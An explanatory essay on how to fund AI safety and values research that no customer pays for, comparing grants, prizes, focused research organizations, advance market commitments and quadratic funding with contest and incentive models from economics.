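# Prizes, grants and other ways to fund AI research that no customer pays for

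## Research without a buyer, and five ways to pay for it

Companies pay for most research on artificial intelligence (AI) because they expect to sell the results, such as a better chatbot, a faster chip or a cheaper way to train a model. Some AI research has no such customer. Nobody makes much money from a public test of how models behave, or from an argument about which moral views an AI assistant should respect, although many people may benefit from them. Governments, foundations and individual donors pay for this work instead. They can give researchers money before the work starts, promise a reward for a result, guarantee a market for a product, set up a temporary organization, or match donations from a crowd. The choice among these methods matters more now because money for AI safety is growing in 2026.

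It is hardest for values research, the study of which values AI systems should follow, whose values those should be, and how to settle conflicts among them. Many of its questions are normative, meaning they concern what people ought to do or value rather than what is the case.

### Why no customer pays

Economists call something a public good when one person's use does not leave less for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. A published research result is also a public good, because any number of laboratories can use the same theorem or test, and its author has no practical way to charge them for it.

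Suppose an AI company spends $10 million on a method that makes assistants less likely to mislead their users, and publishes it. Rivals can then copy the method at little expense. All the products improve, so customers have no new reason to prefer the company that paid. Each firm therefore does better to wait for another to go first, which economists call free-riding, and Blomquist and colleagues think markets may underprovide AI safety for this reason. Kenneth Arrow made the same argument about research in general in 1962, and *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) still bases the case for public funding on it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies it to benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, because whoever builds a good one pays for it while researchers, regulators and corporate customers all use it.

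The market underfunds some kinds of research more than others. Companies have spent heavily on refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for AI companies, contrasts these refinements with exploratory safety research, which has large upfront fixed costs and also benefits competitors. It concludes that the market probably undersupplies exploratory research and that public grants remain essential. Compulsory insurance might fill part of the gap, since insurers gain from fewer accidents, but they would have no reason to fund speculative techniques with no bearing on their policyholders' existing products.

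Companies do have their own motives for some safety work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists three: reputation, regulation, and a more useful product. It sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about better ways of using human feedback, and none were about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another. The counts are more than two years old and leave out unpublished work, so they are better evidence of the pattern than of what the companies do today. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used 1,178 safety and reliability papers to compare five companies with six universities, and found that company research increasingly concentrated on the stages before a product's release.

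Research becomes a public good only when somebody publishes it. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post, describes "safety hoarding", in which a laboratory keeps a safety technique to itself. The company that profits from the technique is in effect its buyer, but outsiders go without it and may spend money rediscovering it. The post also mentions more innocent reasons for not publishing, such as lack of time and fear of misuse. A funder who wants a public good has to ensure that the research is published as well as carried out.

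Values research has even less of a market than most safety research. A company that sells an assistant must give it some values, and will pay for enough work on them to avoid scandal and keep its customers. It has much less reason to pay for a general answer to how people with conflicting moral views should share one assistant. Rivals could use the answer for free, it might require the company to do something its customers dislike, and the public would probably trust the answer less because the company had commissioned it.

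### Push and pull

With push funding, a funder pays chosen people or organizations before they do the work. *The Case for More Pull Financing* (Dissanayake and Camps Adrogué, 2023) describes this as a bet on particular teams. With pull funding, the funder promises money for a result without choosing who will pursue it, and pays only once the result exists.

The timing of payment determines who bears the risk of failure. If the research yields nothing, the funder loses the money under push funding, while a researcher pursuing a pull reward loses their time and whatever they spent. Anyone working toward a pull reward also needs savings, an employer or an investor to support them in the meantime. Clancy and colleagues warn that this can exclude capable people who are short of cash.

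### The five mechanisms

Grants are the most familiar form of push funding. An agency, a foundation or a private donor selects researchers, usually from written proposals, and pays them in advance or reimburses their costs as they work. A grant may support a single question and method or a person's broad agenda, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's renewable seven-year awards do. Grants pay for effort, as *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022) explains. The grantee keeps the money whether or not the work succeeds, so the funder bears the financial risk and the grantee mainly risks reputation and the next grant.

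A focused research organization (FRO) is a time-limited non-profit team, run like a start-up, that builds one defined tool, dataset or method as a public good. When Marblestone and Gamick began launching FROs, they looked for projects that needed 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20 million to $50 million, and three to seven years (*Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, 2025). Philanthropists or governments pay, and Marblestone and Gamick's non-profit, Convergent Research, matches these funders with teams. According to its *Get involved* page, a gift of $10 million or more can anchor a new FRO. This is also push funding, so the funder bears the risk, but the team commits to technical milestones before it starts, and donors can make part of the money depend on progress.

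An inducement prize is a reward, usually a lump sum, that a sponsor announces in advance and pays to whoever first or best meets a stated goal. Some prizes set an absolute standard. The Ansari XPRIZE, for example, offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 kilometres twice in two weeks. Others go to the best entry, as when DARPA, the American defence research agency, offered $2 million for the fastest driverless vehicle over a desert course. Entrants bear the risk that the goal is out of reach or that somebody else gets there first. A retroactive prize rewards finished work that the funder judges deserving, without a goal set in advance or applications. It can reward work that nobody had thought to ask for, but it encourages new work only if researchers expect more such prizes.

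An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy, or to top up the price of, a set quantity of a product that does not yet exist. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the first AMC for vaccines, explain in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) how such AMCs work. Donors pledge a subsidy on each dose of a vaccine that meets technical benchmarks, and the manufacturer in return keeps the price close to the cost of production. The donors pay as doses sell, whereas a prize is paid once, on success. Where buyers also pay part of the price, their willingness to do so tests whether a product that meets the specification is also useful. The manufacturer bears the risk that the research fails and, if the donors have promised only a top-up, the risk that few people want the result.

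Quadratic funding is a rule for matching donations. Individuals give to the projects they value, and a sponsor adds enough that each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. For donations c₁ to cₙ, the project's total is

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proposed the rule for a sponsor who wants to support public goods but does not know which ones, and so lets donors choose. If a hundred people give $1 each, their project receives $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the sponsor adds nothing. The rule does not specify when the money is paid. Donors can back a plan, in which case they and the sponsor bear the risk of failure, or they can back finished work, whose makers have already borne that risk.

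### What the funder knows

Clancy and colleagues wrote their framework for government officials who have to choose among 15 funding mechanisms. The official first considers whether the funder can articulate the problem, specify a solution that someone could verify, and identify the most capable people to work on it. It helps to separate stating a goal from checking a result, because one is sometimes possible without the other. That gives three features to look for in any piece of research: whether the funder can state the goal in advance, whether anyone can check the result, and whether the funder can tell beforehand who will succeed.

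A prize needs a goal specific enough to judge whether an entry has met it. Clancy and colleagues contrast a vague goal, "work to improve pandemic preparedness", with a specific one, a universal vaccine at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus. The vague goal is good enough for a grant, but in a prize it would let the sponsor reject every entry and keep the money, and a court would struggle to overrule that decision. Researchers who foresee this put in less effort or don't enter.

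Verifiability is how easily and reliably an outsider can tell whether a result is good. A proof of an unexpected theorem is highly verifiable, even though no funder could have named the theorem as a goal. A safe AI system is easy to name as a goal, but Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as their example of a problem where a funder may be unable to describe a verified solution or a test for one. Where no test exists, funders rely on judges, and much then depends on judge agreement, meaning how far independent evaluators give the same work the same score or rank.

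Funders judge who will succeed by looking at track records, proposals and the opinions of other experts. If these are good guides, the funder can pick a team and spare others from duplicating the work. An open competition has an advantage when they are poor guides, because people who privately know they can do the job will come forward. All three features are matters of degree.

### Two example questions

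Question A is the task of reducing, by a measured amount, how often an assistant changes its moral advice when the same case is reworded. A sponsor could describe the whole goal on one page. The test would use several hundred moral dilemmas, each paired with a variant that keeps the moral conflict the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gives suitable instructions for writing the variants: delete one inessential sentence, or change one irrelevant detail such as the weather, and alter no more than about a tenth of the text. The tester would give the assistant both versions and count the pairs on which its verdicts differ. A team that halves that number on dilemmas it has never seen has met the goal, and anyone with the test set and access to the assistant can repeat the count.

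The sponsor would still need to choose the test carefully. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five recent model families on ten reworded pairs, and every family kept its verdict on at least nine. This suggests that simple rewording seldom changes such models' verdicts, and with only ten pairs, a single changed verdict moves the score by ten percentage points. A useful contest would need many more cases, and harder ones.

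It would also need some protection against empty success, since an assistant that condemned everything would never change its verdict. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a less obvious case, in which the order of the answer options changed instead of the wording. Before training, a model changed its verdict on 14.3% of highly ambiguous dilemmas when the options were reversed; after training, it did so on 6.6%. But its rate of moral sycophancy, or siding with whichever party to a conflict was telling the story, barely moved, from 45.3% to 44.0%. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, did better on both measures (2.1% and 26.8%). This is somewhat encouraging for a pull funder, because a sponsor who fixes the target but not the method leaves room for the cheap solution. But under question A, anyone can check only whether moral advice is consistent, and consistent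 advice can still be bad.

Question B, which is still open, is whose values an assistant should follow when its users' moral views conflict. Two users might each have a father who can no longer live alone. One believes that children owe their parents care at home, no matter how much they must sacrifice, and the other believes they have no such duty. The assistant could advise each user according to that user's own beliefs. It could also follow the majority view in their country, follow the view of the company that built it, look for advice both users could accept, or lay out the considerations without recommending anything.

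Each of these is a moral and political position, and any test that ranked them would depend on a moral and political judgment. A sponsor who scores proposals by the share of satisfied users is counting every user's approval equally, while one who scores them by how the unhappiest group fares gives that group priority. Surveys can show how people disagree, but not whose view should prevail. Since no measurement would oblige everybody to accept that question B had been answered, a sponsor has no result to write into the rules as the condition for releasing the money.

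An answer may still be valuable. A researcher might show that two rival principles lead to the same advice in nearly every ordinary case, which would narrow the dispute to the remaining cases. Other researchers might find a consequence of a popular principle that its supporters had missed, or work out a procedure that companies can apply. Careful readers can use all of these results and still reject the author's conclusion. Two competent judges with different moral premises can agree that every step of an argument follows and still disagree about whether it deserves a prize. Waiting ten years to judge a proposal helps less than it would with a vaccine, because even if most companies have adopted the proposal by then, they may have done so only because it was convenient.

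It is also unclear who would do well on question B. A philosopher's record of well-argued papers is decent evidence that the next one will be well argued, but much weaker evidence that it will be right. Political scientists, lawyers and engineers who build assistants could all claim some relevant expertise. A funder could still commission parts of the work that have a clear end point, such as a dataset of cases on which users in different countries disagree, and check them on delivery. The dataset would record what people think about the two fathers, but it wouldn't settle what the assistant should advise.

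## What economic theory says about paying for effort and paying for results

A researcher usually knows more than the funder about how hard a problem is, how good they are at solving it and how many hours they have put in, while the funder may know more about what an answer would be worth. Since the early 1980s, economists have used formal models to work out how best to pay people when the two sides know different things. Nearly all of these models assume that people work only for money. This is not true of most philosophers and AI researchers, but assuming it makes it easy to see what each kind of payment encourages.

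### Who knows the value and who knows the cost

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, describe this as the first formal treatment of how the choice should depend on who knows what. They start with the simplest case, in which everybody can see the value and cost of every project. The sponsor then picks the projects with the largest benefit over cost and pays for them on delivery. Nobody needs a patent, which would only let its holder charge a high price and leave some people without the invention.

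Patents become more attractive when companies know an invention's value and cost and the sponsor knows neither. A company that expects an invention to earn $5 million will spend $2 million developing it without convincing an official, and if the company is wrong, it loses its own money.

A prize can do the same job without the high price, provided the sponsor knows what the result is worth. Suppose a result is worth $1 million to the public, only one researcher is qualified to pursue it, and the sponsor offers $1 million. The researcher will go ahead if the work would cost them $600,000, but not if it would cost $1.2 million. Both decisions are right, and the sponsor doesn't need to know the cost.

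A contract suits a sponsor who knows the cost of the research but not its value. The sponsor offers to reimburse the $600,000 cost and asks the researcher whether the result would be worth more than that. The researcher makes no profit either way, so they have no reason to lie. But the sponsor must be able to check that the work took place, or judge the result afterwards. Otherwise, as Gallini and Scotchmer point out, the researcher can spend the money on something else and deliver poor work.

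Nobody can patent a moral argument, so patents can't reward values research. Some methods of pricing a result that the sponsor cannot judge are also unsuitable. In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that the government auction each patent to rival firms, use the winning bid to estimate the invention's value, and pay the inventor that amount. The government would then usually put the invention in the public domain, but sell the patent just often enough to keep firms bidding honestly. This works only if firms want to own the result. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) describes a simpler method from the silk trade in Lyon, where a committee paid for improvements to weaving according to measures such as how many weavers adopted them. Adoption was a fair measure of value there because weavers had money at stake in choosing a better technique, but it is a poor measure for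 moral principles.

Maurer and Scotchmer also object to the assumption in Wright's model that all the competitors have the same idea and only the sponsor doesn't know it. Sometimes an idea is scarce, meaning that only one person has thought of it and nobody else has noticed the need. A sponsor cannot post a performance standard for something it has not imagined. It can only wait and let judges "know it when they see it". Maurer and Scotchmer call this a blue-sky prize, and it works much like a retroactive prize. It is then difficult to make the payment reflect the value of what arrived.

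These models give limited practical guidance. Kudymowa and colleagues found no consensus in economic theory about when to choose prizes over grants or patents. They also report that the prizes in the models differ a lot from those sponsors run, partly because theorists have mostly studied prizes as a replacement for patents.

### Hidden ability and hidden effort

*Push or Pull?* (Rietzke 2015) compares grants with prizes. In its model, a researcher's chance of success depends on their ability, on effort that the funder cannot see, and on spending that the funder can check, such as laboratory equipment. Everyone can verify whether the project succeeded.

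When only researchers' ability is hidden from the funder, a grant is cheaper than a prize. For example, a project might need $30,000 of equipment, and one kind of researcher might have a 60% chance of success while another has a 30% chance. A funder who cannot tell them apart, and wants either kind to take part, must offer a prize of $100,000, because 30% of $100,000 just covers the weaker researcher's costs. The stronger researcher would then spend $30,000 for an expected $60,000. A grant for the equipment would cost the funder $30,000 whichever kind of researcher received it.

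When the funder cannot observe effort, a prize has the advantage over a grant, because a grantee gets the money even without trying. When the funder can observe neither ability nor effort, the best choice depends on how much researchers already want to succeed for their own reasons. If they have a strong motive of their own, a grant alone can be best, because better equipment makes their effort more productive and so more worth making. If they have little such motive, the funder in Rietzke's model reimburses the equipment and adds a prize for success.

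Philosophical work needs little equipment and consists almost entirely of thinking, which funders cannot observe, so a researcher with little motive of their own would need a prize. But Rietzke's prize depends on a verifiable success, and no one can verify an answer to question B, about whose values an assistant should follow when its users disagree.

### Contests

A research contest can commit the sponsor to paying one of the entrants, so that it cannot reject every entry to avoid paying. This works even when a court cannot check the quality of the entries, because the court only needs to check that somebody received the money. Since the sponsor must pay somebody, it has no reason to choose anyone but the best entrant.

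*Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) analyses contests for research whose inputs nobody can observe and whose results no court can verify. Entrants pay for a series of attempts, each partly a matter of luck, and the sponsor gives a fixed prize for the most valuable result. Judges only have to rank the entries, which is easier than measuring their value, and ranking need not weaken the incentive. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) showed that paying workers by rank can produce the same efficient effort as paying them by output, if the workers do not mind risk.

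How much work a contest produces depends on how closely the judging tracks effort. A standard formula, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, makes this precise. If n entrants compete for a prize V and entrant i spends xᵢ on the work, that entrant's chance of winning is

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

The exponent r measures how strongly effort affects the result. At r = 0 the contest is a lottery. Suppose ten people enter, and one works twice as hard as each of the others. That person's chance of winning rises from 10% to 18% if r is 1, but only to 12% if r is 0.3. The value of r can be low because the judges are careless or disagree, or because luck matters more than work in solving the problem.

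Each entrant keeps spending until another dollar of effort adds only a dollar to their expected winnings, Vpᵢ. If all the entrants are alike, that happens when each spends

x = rV(n − 1) / n²

The formula holds as long as r is not much above 1. With a prize of $100,000 it gives these results:

| Entrants | Each spends, r = 1 | Total, r = 1 | Each spends, r = 0.3 | Total, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
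| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $7,500 | $15,000 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $2,700 | $27,000 |
| 100 | $990 | $99,000 | $297 | $29,700 |

With ten entrants, a $100,000 prize draws $90,000 worth of effort under good judging and $27,000 under poor judging. The entrants keep the rest. Under poor judging (r = 0.3), each puts in $2,700 worth of effort and wins $10,000 on average, for an average gain of $7,300. To get $90,000 worth of effort from the same ten people under poor judging, the sponsor would have to offer about $333,000.

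More entrants raise total effort a little but sharply reduce each person's effort. Taylor reached the same conclusion about individual effort in his model, and therefore found that free entry is not the best design. How much this matters depends on the problem. If a good answer takes somebody three months, a hundred people who each spend a few days will not produce it. But if each of ten entrants has an independent 20% chance of stumbling on a solution, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A contest works well for that kind of problem, as long as somebody recognizes the solution.

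A prize also gives the sponsor little control over who enters. Maurer and Scotchmer imagine a $100 prize and two firms that could do the work for $60 and $70. If both enter, each can expect only $50, so just one will, and it could easily be the more expensive one. Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, studied how a sponsor could auction places in a contest so that the best-qualified take part when contestants have different costs. In values research, though, the people willing to pay the most for a place might be those with the most money or the strongest interest in a particular answer, rather than the best thinkers.

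Sponsors must also decide whether to give all the money to the winner. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) finds that the answer depends on how common very large strokes of luck are. When they are rare, a single prize produces the most effort. When they are fairly common, as in the sales of creative products, spreading the money over several ranks produces more. This is probably because a diligent entrant has little hope of beating someone else's extraordinary luck, but can still move from eighth place to fifth by working harder.

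### A grant whose holder may shirk

Suppose the sponsor gives the $100,000 to one researcher as a grant. In a model where people care only about money, a researcher who will never apply for another grant does no work or, in Maurer and Scotchmer's phrase, goes to the beach. Even with poor judging, the contest produces more work.

Most researchers do hope to apply again, and Maurer and Scotchmer show how far this can go towards solving the problem. Let ρ be the size of each grant, c the cost of doing the work properly, λ the number of fundable ideas the researcher has per year, and i the annual interest rate at which they discount the future. Shirking saves c today. If the funder notices and never pays again, the researcher loses the surplus on all future grants, which is worth λ(ρ − c)/i. They therefore do the work if

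c ≤ λρ / (λ + i)

At an interest rate of 5%, somebody with one fundable idea a year will carry out a project funded at $100,000 if it costs them up to about $95,000. For somebody with one idea every ten years, the limit is about $67,000. The system therefore favors people who have ideas often, even though the funder cannot observe how often they have them, because people with few ideas gain little from staying in it. At its best it also buys slightly more effort than the good contest, $95,000 compared with $90,000, and all of it comes from one person who can work at length. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the funder picked the right person.

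The argument assumes that the funder notices when a grantee fails to deliver. If the funder catches shirking only with probability q, qλ replaces λ in the formula. A researcher who has an idea every year but would be caught shirking one time in ten has the same incentive as one who has an idea every ten years and would always be caught. A fund that will close next year cannot threaten to withhold later grants, so it must rely on the researcher's conscience or on other funders hearing about what happened.

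Grants and prizes are also less different in practice than these models suggest, because some grants partly reward results. Gallini and Scotchmer observe that a reputation for past work may be enough to win a grant, and that in some cases much of the research is already complete when the money arrives.

### When judges reward polish over insight

In the contest formula, r measures how much effort affects the outcome, but not whether the effort is of any use. Entrants in an essay contest can spend their time on working out a new argument or on making an ordinary one read well. Suppose judges form a score by combining insight and polish like this:

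score = insight¹⁻ʷ × polishʷ

Here w is the weight the judges give to polish, and each entrant's chance of winning depends on the score in the same way it previously depended on effort. Entrants still spend the same total, but they put a share w of it into polish. With ten entrants, r = 1 and w = 0.8, they spend $72,000 on polish and $18,000 on insight, for a total of $90,000. They spent more on insight in the poorly judged contest, where r was 0.3 and all $27,000 went into it. More consistent judging can therefore make a contest worse if the judges give too much weight to polish.

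This formula is fairly favorable to the sponsor, because an entry with no insight would score zero. If judges instead add insight and polish, and a dollar spent on polish raises the score more than a dollar spent on insight, entrants spend everything on polish.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the general argument. In its model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, some easier to measure than others, and the employer can pay a bonus for whatever it measures. When the tasks compete for the same hours, a bonus for one draws attention away from the rest. So the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be on all the tasks that compete with it. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even though part of the work can be measured well.

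Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is the proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also think the theory helps explain why a magazine may pay a freelance writer by the word but a staff reporter a fixed salary.

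People who work only for bonuses would do nothing for a fixed wage, so the argument holds only if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. That seems plausible for researchers who chose a badly paid subject because it interests them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer can limit outside work, which makes the main task more attractive without a bonus, or divide the tasks between two people. One person does everything that is easy to measure, with strong incentives, and the other does the rest for a steady salary. In values research, the person who builds a dataset of moral disagreements should not also be the one who thinks about what follows from them, because a bonus for the size of the dataset would draw time away from the thinking.

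### Paying people to explore

The contest and grant models treat effort as a quantity. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a researcher who may work hard but on something too safe. The model has two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the researcher can shirk, use a familiar method with a known chance of success, or try a new one whose chance of success nobody knows. The funder sees the successes and failures but not the method used.

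Suppose the familiar method works half the time. The new one has a 40% chance of working the first time, but if it does, everybody raises their estimate of its chance of working again to 90%. A researcher who uses the familiar method twice can expect one success. One who tries the new method first, then repeats it if it worked or switches to the familiar one if it failed, can expect 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.06 successes. The new method is worth trying, although it will probably fail the first time.

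A bonus for early success would discourage the researcher from trying a new method, since the familiar one is more likely to earn it (50% against 40%). A bonus for two successes in a row would encourage exploration, because the explorer has a 36% chance of earning it and the cautious researcher only 25%. Manso's best contract for exploration therefore pays nothing for early success and rewards later success instead. It also pays a bonus for success after an early failure, so that a researcher whose idea has failed still has a reason to work. Under this contract, a researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

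Sometimes the contract pays for early failure. Suppose the familiar method succeeds 80% of the time, while the new one has a 70% chance of working the first time and will always work if it works once. An early failure is then 1.5 times as likely under the new method (30% against 20%), while two successes in a row are only slightly more likely (70% against 64%), so an early failure is better evidence than two successes that the researcher tried something new. Paying for failure also makes shirking more attractive, so the funder has to keep a large reward for later success as well.

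All of this requires a funder who can commit for both periods. With one-period contracts, inducing exploration costs more and is sometimes impossible. A seven-year award is closer to what Manso recommends than a grant that comes up for renewal every year, and a contest with a single early deadline is the furthest of the three. Economists have since tested the prediction in the laboratory and on working scientists.

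Manso's advice is in some tension with the grant model of Maurer and Scotchmer, in which the threat of losing future money keeps researchers honest. Manso finds that the threat of dismissal after a failure can help or hurt, because it deters shirking but also pushes researchers towards methods that rarely fail. A funder would like to cut off researchers who did not work and keep those who worked on something that failed. Maurer and Scotchmer acknowledge that their argument needs changing if honest researchers can fail, and suggest that the funder also look at a researcher's past successes, which it can do only if it can recognize a success.

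### Questions A and B

Question A asked for an assistant that changes its moral advice less often when somebody rewords the case. A prize suits this goal because the sponsor can decide what halving the rate of changed advice would be worth without knowing what it would cost. The sponsor can also raise r by paying for a longer test. If an assistant's true rate of changed verdicts is 10%, a test with ten pairs of dilemmas has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, so luck could easily decide the winner. With 300 pairs, the standard error is about 1.7 points.

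The multitasking problem remains, because an assistant can become more consistent by giving worse advice. The sponsor could set a minimum standard for the advice, but judging its quality would bring back some of the difficulty that a countable target avoids. Manso's model also suggests allowing several years or several rounds if the sponsor hopes for a new method and not just careful tuning of an old one.

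Most of these models are hard to apply to question B because they assume that somebody can eventually recognize a good result. A funder can see that a competent report on question B has arrived, but not whether its conclusion is right. In Wright's model, the sponsor must know the result's value in advance or learn it on delivery. Taylor's model needs no court, but the sponsor must still be able to tell which entry is most valuable. In the grant model, the funder must notice a failure to deliver, and in Manso's model, the later reward depends on a later success.

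Adding judges would raise r by averaging out carelessness and mood, but it would not restore the assumption. When judges start from different moral premises, the average score partly measures how well an essay matches the panel's views. Entrants who can guess those views will write to match them, which has the same effect on the contest as a preference for polish.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is the closest fit for question B, because it allows for an employer who never observes the benefit of the work. In that case, the best contract is a steady salary with weak bonuses or none, for someone who would do a fair amount of the work anyway. But the employer in the model still knows which uses of the worker's time are valuable on average. Two funders with different moral premises could disagree about that too, for instance about whether a year spent defending majority rule as the answer to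 question B was worthwhile.

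## Quadratic funding in theory and in live rounds

Quadratic funding relies on a crowd of donors to choose projects, whereas a contest needs judges who can recognize the best entry and a grant program needs staff who can tell which researchers to trust. A project whose donors give c₁, c₂, …, cₙ receives a total of F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)², so for the same sum donated, many small gifts bring in more than a few large ones. Under certain assumptions, this formula gives every public good the socially optimal amount of money.

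### Why the formula uses square roots

Suppose 100 people would benefit from the same piece of research, and each would value it at 2√F dollars if its budget were F dollars. Each person gains $20 from a budget of $100 and $200 from a budget of $10,000. Adding one more dollar to the budget is worth 1/√F dollars to each person. The group should keep adding money until another dollar is worth just one dollar to all 100 people combined, which happens when 100/√F = 1, or at a budget of $10,000.

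Ordinary donations would raise $1. A donor pays the full cost of a gift but gets only their own share of the benefit, so giving stops once 1/√F, a donor's own benefit from another dollar, falls to 1.

Quadratic funding makes each gift go further. Let S be the sum of the square roots of all the gifts, so that F = S². If donor i gives slightly more, the budget grows by S/√cᵢ for each extra dollar. When 100 people have given $1 each, S is 100, and a small extra gift from any of them adds about 100 times its own size. Write Vᵢ′ for the value to donor i of one more dollar in the budget. The donor keeps giving until the last dollar they give brings them a dollar of value:

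Vᵢ′ × S/√cᵢ = 1, which means Vᵢ′ = √cᵢ / S

Now add this up over all the donors. The square roots on the right add up to S, so

V₁′ + V₂′ + … + Vₙ′ = S / S = 1

That is the condition for the right budget. In the example, each person gives $1 and the project gets its $10,000. Buterin and colleagues prove the result for any project whose benefits grow with its budget at a diminishing rate. Donors can differ in their tastes, and anyone can propose a new project at any time. A majority vote on budgets does worse because it reflects the median voter's preference. Research that matters greatly to ten people out of a hundred would lose the vote, but those ten could still fund it through their gifts.

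### The sponsor's bill

The proof assumes that the sponsor can pay whatever the formula demands. If everybody gives $1, the bill grows like this:

| Donors | Their gifts | Project's budget | Sponsor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 | $100 | 90% |
| 100 | $100 | $10,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000,000 | 99.99% |

Freitas, an economist who has studied the rule, concludes in the forum post *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* that it is a poor way to raise money. It suits a sponsor who already has the money and wants to learn what people value.

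A sponsor with a limited pool can scale the match down. Buterin and colleagues mix the formula with ordinary donations:

F = α(√c₁ + … + √cₙ)² + (1 − α)(c₁ + … + cₙ)

With α at 0.1, a hundred gifts of $1 bring a project $1,090 instead of $10,000. Each gift adds less to the project's funding, so people stop giving sooner. With many donors, they stop when another dollar would still produce about 1/α dollars of benefit, or $10 here. Every project ends up underfunded, but Buterin and colleagues argue that the shortfall is about equally severe for all of them, so the sponsor still divides the pool sensibly.

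*Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) shows that the shortfall differs between projects. The differences grow when the pool is small, when there are many donors, and when some projects have evenly sized gifts while others depend on a few large ones. In *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022), Pasquini proposed a modified rule that divides a limited pool correctly, but only if everyone has perfect information. A sponsor cannot know in advance which α will use up the pool, so platforms calculate it after the gifts arrive. Freitas points out that the original proof does not cover α set this way.

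### Fake accounts and cartels

Quadratic funding gives a project a larger match when more people contribute, so one person can profit by posing as many. Somebody who gives $100 to their own project from one account gets $100 back. If they instead give $1 from each of 100 accounts, they get $10,000. Scaling down the match reduces the profit, but at α = 0.1 the same trick still turns $100 into $1,090. Buterin and colleagues warn that without fraud control the system would become "a money pump for the first fraudster to come along". They recommend identity checks, audits of small groups that attract large matches, and fines much larger than the amount stolen.

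Real people can collude too. Buterin and colleagues imagine 100 people who each give $1,000 to a sham project at α = 0.1 and share the proceeds. Ignoring the small unmatched part of the gifts, the project receives $1 million and each member makes a profit of $9,000. But a member who secretly gives nothing still collects $9,801, which is $801 more than the profit from contributing. Every member has the same incentive to cheat, so the cartel tends to collapse.

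Pasquini replies that this holds for a single round. Gitcoin, the main platform to use the rule, was holding a round every two or three months, and cartel members who expect to meet again can punish a cheat by withholding their gifts next time. A cartel can also survive some cheating. If 25 project teams agree to back one another and the sponsor has unlimited money, the deal pays off for a team if at least a fifth of them keep their word. If the formula calls for 20 times the money in the pool, about 60% must keep their word. People in a small research field know and like one another's work, so an auditor would struggle to tell a cartel from colleagues supporting projects they like.

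### Donors who have to guess

The effect of a gift depends on S, and therefore on what everyone else gives. Buterin and colleagues assume that donors know one another's preferences and can work out what others will give. In *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*, Freitas and Maldonado (2022) assume instead that donors know their own preferences but only the probabilities of everyone else's. They find that the budget is then optimal only in "knife-edge" cases.

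They show this for value functions of the form V = βF^(1−η)/(1−η), where β is how much a person cares about the project and η is how quickly extra money loses its value. If people share the same η but differ in β, the result is efficient only when η is exactly 1/2, as in the example above, where V = 2√F. Each person in that example does best to give $1 whatever the others do, so a wrong guess about the others does no harm. When η is higher, people want to give less if others give more, and when it is lower, they want to give more. In both cases, wrong guesses about what others will give lead to inefficient budgets.

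The size of the loss depends heavily on η. Freitas and Maldonado simulated groups of up to 200 people, each equally likely to value the project at a standard amount or at twice that amount. They compared quadratic funding with a planner who sets one budget knowing those odds but nothing about the actual people. With η at 1/4, quadratic funding lost about a quarter as much as the planner in large groups. With η at 1, the two did about equally well. With η at 1.5, a common estimate for ordinary consumption, quadratic funding lost nearly four times as much as the planner in a group of 200.

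Quadratic funding is also always inefficient when donors are unsure whether a project deserves any money. This result matters more than the previous one for research on open questions, because few people could say with confidence that a study of question B, about whose values an assistant should follow, deserves a budget at all.

Freitas also doubts that donors would do the arithmetic. If 999 people have given $1 each and the thousandth donor raises a gift from $1 to $2, the project gains about $829. Freitas expects most people to give whatever feels right and hope for a good match, and the efficiency proof does not cover donors who behave that way.

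### Gitcoin's early rounds

Gitcoin is a crowdfunding platform for open-source software, much of it for Ethereum, a network that keeps a shared public record of transactions. Companies and foundations supply a pool of matching funds for each round. Staff check the projects, donors give for a couple of weeks, and the platform then calculates each project's match and scales the matches to fit the pool.

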